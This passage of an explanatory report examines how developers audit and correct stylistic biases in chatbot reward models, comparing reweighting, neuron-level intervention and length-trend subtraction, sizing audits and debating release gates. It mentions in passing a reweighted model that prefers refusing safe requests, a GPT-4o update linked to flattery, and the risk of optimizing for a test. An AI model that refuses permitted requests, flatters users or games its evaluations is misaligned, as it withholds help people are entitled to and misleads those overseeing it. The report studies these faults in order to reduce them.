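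Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so the researchers could look for the cause of the loss. They found 2,112 pairs in which people had chosen a full answer over a refusal less than half as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers set those weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss fell from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on the Hard comparisons remained.

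Calculating the weights took about 2,000 GPU-hours before any retraining. The same weights also worked on a smaller and a larger Gemma 2 model, so a developer could calculate them once and reuse them. They were much less effective on a Llama model.

### Correcting the score without retraining

Some methods leave the reward model's parameters unchanged and change how it computes each score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces one such method, CIRM (Causal Intervention for Reward Models), which covers five attributes: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of words repeated from the prompt.

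CIRM first runs the reward model on 500 examples and finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each attribute, positively or negatively. Whenever the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values from the 500 examples, so it no longer varies with attributes such as length. An automatic search determines how many neurons to hold at their medians for each attribute.

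The researchers tested CIRM on two open-weight reward models. It fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a small model, and 0.085% in FsfairX. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while its Easy accuracy fell by half a percentage point. FsfairX's Hard accuracy fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%.

CIRM is advertised as avoiding a trade-off between the two kinds of comparison. At least for FsfairX, it seems to do so because it corrects very little. When FsfairX picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, the best was longer than the worst 63.2% of the time without CIRM and 63.4% with it. Policies trained on the corrected choices scored one or two points higher on AlpacaEval, but those gains may be noise.

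The method also selects neurons by correlation, so it is subject to confounding. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, some of the neurons that track length may also track thoroughness.

Testers who have the reward model's weights can instead remove a direction from its hidden state or, as Sun and colleagues did, suppress components of a sparse autoencoder.

### How an average hides overcorrection

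The CIRM experiments include a rival method that needs no access to the reward model's internals. Locally weighted regression estimates how reward varies with length across many answers and subtracts that trend from each score. Its results on FsfairX are the clearest published example of a good average hiding an overcorrection. The table also includes the reweighted model from *Patterning in Practice*:

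| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| with length trend subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| with CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| with reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, safe requests only | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 87.8 |
| with reweighted data, safe requests only | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 72.2 |

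A successful correction should lower Easy accuracy, because some of the original 88.4% came from a preference for elaborate answers that happened to favour the correct one. If style stopped mattering and every style carried the same information, the three columns would be about equal. Overcorrection is clear when Easy accuracy falls well below Hard accuracy. For FsfairX, the gap went from 39 points in favour of the elaborate answer to 20 points against it, while the average stayed the same.

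Even the three columns can be misleading when they combine all kinds of requests. Across all requests, the reweighted Gemma model's Easy accuracy is still higher than its Hard accuracy, so it appears to have kept a weaker version of its old preference. On safe requests, however, the preference has reversed. A developer therefore has to compare the columns separately for each kind of request.

Subtracting a trend is especially likely to overcorrect, because the trend is a naive estimate of the effect of length, and Reber and colleagues found such estimates to be much too large. A safer correction would subtract only the effect measured in a rewriting experiment.

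The overcorrection also affected the policies. A Gemma policy trained on FsfairX's adjusted choices wrote shorter answers than it had before that training. With the other reward model, GRM, adjusting for length raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.62, and a simple penalty on length raised it to 0.66. The newer Skywork reward models penalize padding heavily, which suggests that developers can overcorrect in ordinary training too.

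Benchmarks that average over several faults have the same weakness. When He and colleagues retrained their Skywork reward model against its suspected faults, its average on RewardHackBench rose slightly, but its accuracy in the flattery category fell from 79.5% to 77.1%. For the two older reward models, by far the largest gains came from rejecting off-topic answers, which has little to do with register.

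### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What the developer must have | Cost | Main side effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | The ability to retrain | 500 to 1,000 rewritten answers per attribute | Possible overcorrection for lists and flattery |
| Length and content pairs (Kim and colleagues) | The ability to retrain the whole model | Over 400,000 pairs | Accuracy on ordinary chat fell to chance |
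| Reweighted data (*Patterning in Practice*) | The weights and the original training data | About 2,000 GPU-hours, then retraining | Preference for refusing safe requests |
| Fixed neurons (CIRM) | The weights | A search over 500 examples | Little correction in one of two reward models |
| Subtracted length trend | Only the scores | Very little | Reversed preference for length |

For most register preferences, the first row is the sensible place to start. The pairs are easy to produce, and the developer has already written suitable instructions for the rewriter during the audit. The test afterwards should use a different rewriter, in case the reward model has only learned to recognize the first rewriter's output.

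There is little evidence that these corrections work on features of register other than length and layout. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports success against sycophancy, but it compares its method with only two others, because most existing corrections were designed for length or had no public code. Nobody seems to have tested these corrections on dialect, or on hedging that the evidence justifies. If the preference comes from a separate reward that the product doesn't need, the developer can remove that reward, as OpenAI did after finding the source of the goblins.

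### How many pairs an audit needs

A tester can work out the size of an audit before buying a single rewrite. Let δ be the smallest effect worth detecting and s the standard deviation of the reward differences between paired answers. The number of pairs needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / δ²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. If s is 2 and δ is 0.25, then n = 2.80² × 4 / 0.0625, or about 500 pairs.

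An audit of 40 attributes needs a stricter level for each test. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 40, which raises z₁ to 3.23:

| Plan | Level for each test | Pairs per test | Pairs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 5% | 500 | 500 |
| 40 attributes | 0.125% | 1,060 | 42,400 |
| 40 attributes on each of 20 topics | 0.00625% | 1,500 | 1.2 million |

Testing 40 attributes instead of one only doubles the number of pairs that each attribute needs after the Bonferroni correction. Testing each topic separately makes the audit large, but mixing the topics would hide preferences like the one for triple spaces. A reasonable compromise is to screen all the topics with small samples, then run the full test on fresh prompts for the combinations of topic and attribute that look suspicious. Only those combinations then count towards the correction.

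Human judgements cost much more than rewriting. At the price Reber and colleagues paid to rewrite film reviews, 42,400 pairs would cost about $100, though chatbot answers are often longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per submission and collected three judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. If each submission covered one judgement, the same panel for 40 attributes would cost $12,000, and three raters per pair are too few for a reliable majority.

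The calculation assumes the pairs are independent, so each should come from a different prompt. It also requires a value for s, which the tester can estimate from a pilot of about 100 pairs.

To clear an attribute such as formality, the tester needs a 95% interval that lies entirely between −0.25 and 0.25. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. With 500 pairs, the interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the estimate. If formality appears to add 0.15, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.33, which includes both zero and effects above the 0.25 threshold. With 1,060 pairs, the interval extends only 0.12 each way, so any estimate between −0.13 and 0.13 would clear formality.

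### Who sets the threshold

The 0.25 in this example is arbitrary. A gap of that size gives the higher-scoring answer only a 56% chance of winning a comparison, but its effect on the policy depends on β. In the idealised case, a register that starts in 10% of answers would rise to 20% with β at 0.3 and to 58% with β at 0.1.

The developer can therefore start from the largest change that users should see and work backwards. If the limit is a rise from 10% to 20% and β is 0.1, the threshold has to be about 0.08, and testing one attribute takes about 4,800 pairs. These figures depend on all the formula's simplifications, so they indicate the scale of the audit but can't guarantee the result.

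The people who trained the reward model shouldn't set the threshold alone, since they have the most to lose from a delay. The team responsible for the product's written standards could set it instead, with advice from the people a preference would affect, such as speakers of African American English for a preference about dialect. Whoever sets the threshold should do so before seeing any scores. Otherwise they may accept a gap of 0.3 because the launch is a week away.

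A useful record of the audit would include:

- the exact versions of the reward model and rewriters, the instructions for rewriting, and the weights if training combines several rewards;
- every attribute and topic tested, including those with no effect;
- the size of each effect with its interval, and a sample of the pairs;
- the standard for each attribute, the threshold, and the date when someone set it;
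- any correction, with the results of tests in both directions;
- who decided to proceed, and why, if the reward model failed a test.

The first item matters because a later change can undo an earlier result, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update.

### What developers publish

OpenAI publishes a standard for tone, its Model Spec, and some results. OpenAI says the Model Spec also explains how to adapt the default style. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test whether OpenAI's models follow the document, including its sections on personality and style. Each prompt comes with a short description of what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and an answer counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7.

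GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the judge. This may be a coincidence, but a judge that shares a model's preferences could fail to detect its faults.

Guo and Wolfe call the test a "low-resolution view". It has 596 prompts for 225 points in the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three each, so it could detect a model that ignores a rule about tone but not a gradual drift in register. It also tests the answers of finished models, so a poor score can't show whether the reward was responsible. The method would be easy to adapt, though. To check the scoring instructions, the researchers wrote example answers that people labelled as compliant or not. A developer could score the same answers with the reward model and see whether the compliant ones get higher rewards.

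Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is its constitution. Anthropic publishes its test results in system cards, the reports that developers release about new models. According to its opening summary, the card for Claude Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity skills, an alignment assessment, model welfare and users' experiences. These are also assessments of the finished model.

It is unclear whether any major developer has published a preference audit of the reward models behind its chatbot. OpenAI's analysis of its Nerdy reward comes close, but the company did it only after the mentions of goblins had reached users. Companies may well run such audits privately.

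### Should a release depend on an audit?

The GPT-4o episode is the best argument for making an audit a condition of release. A required test for flattery would have measured what made the expert testers uneasy and made the result part of the decision. An audit before training could also stop a habit like the goblins from passing into the next model's training data.

One objection is that nobody has shown how well these audits predict what users will see. Policies never learn some of the preferences that an audit finds, and they can pick up habits that it misses. A strict rule could therefore delay a harmless model or approve a bad one. Developers under pressure to pass might also optimize for the test. Subtracting the length trend shows this risk, because the correction would have looked very successful on a test that used only Hard comparisons. An audit before training also can't account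 for later changes in a judge that keeps learning, like DeepSeek's.

These objections rule out a single pass mark for every register. If an audit finds that a reward model likes lists a little more than users do, the developer can note it and release the model anyway. The objections are weaker where the developer already has a written rule and a breach could hurt people, as with flattery towards someone in distress or false confidence in medical answers. In those cases, a failed audit should block training until the developer corrects the reward or a named person accepts the risk in writing. Release should also depend on testing the finished model for the same fault, which can appear even if the reward model passed its audit.
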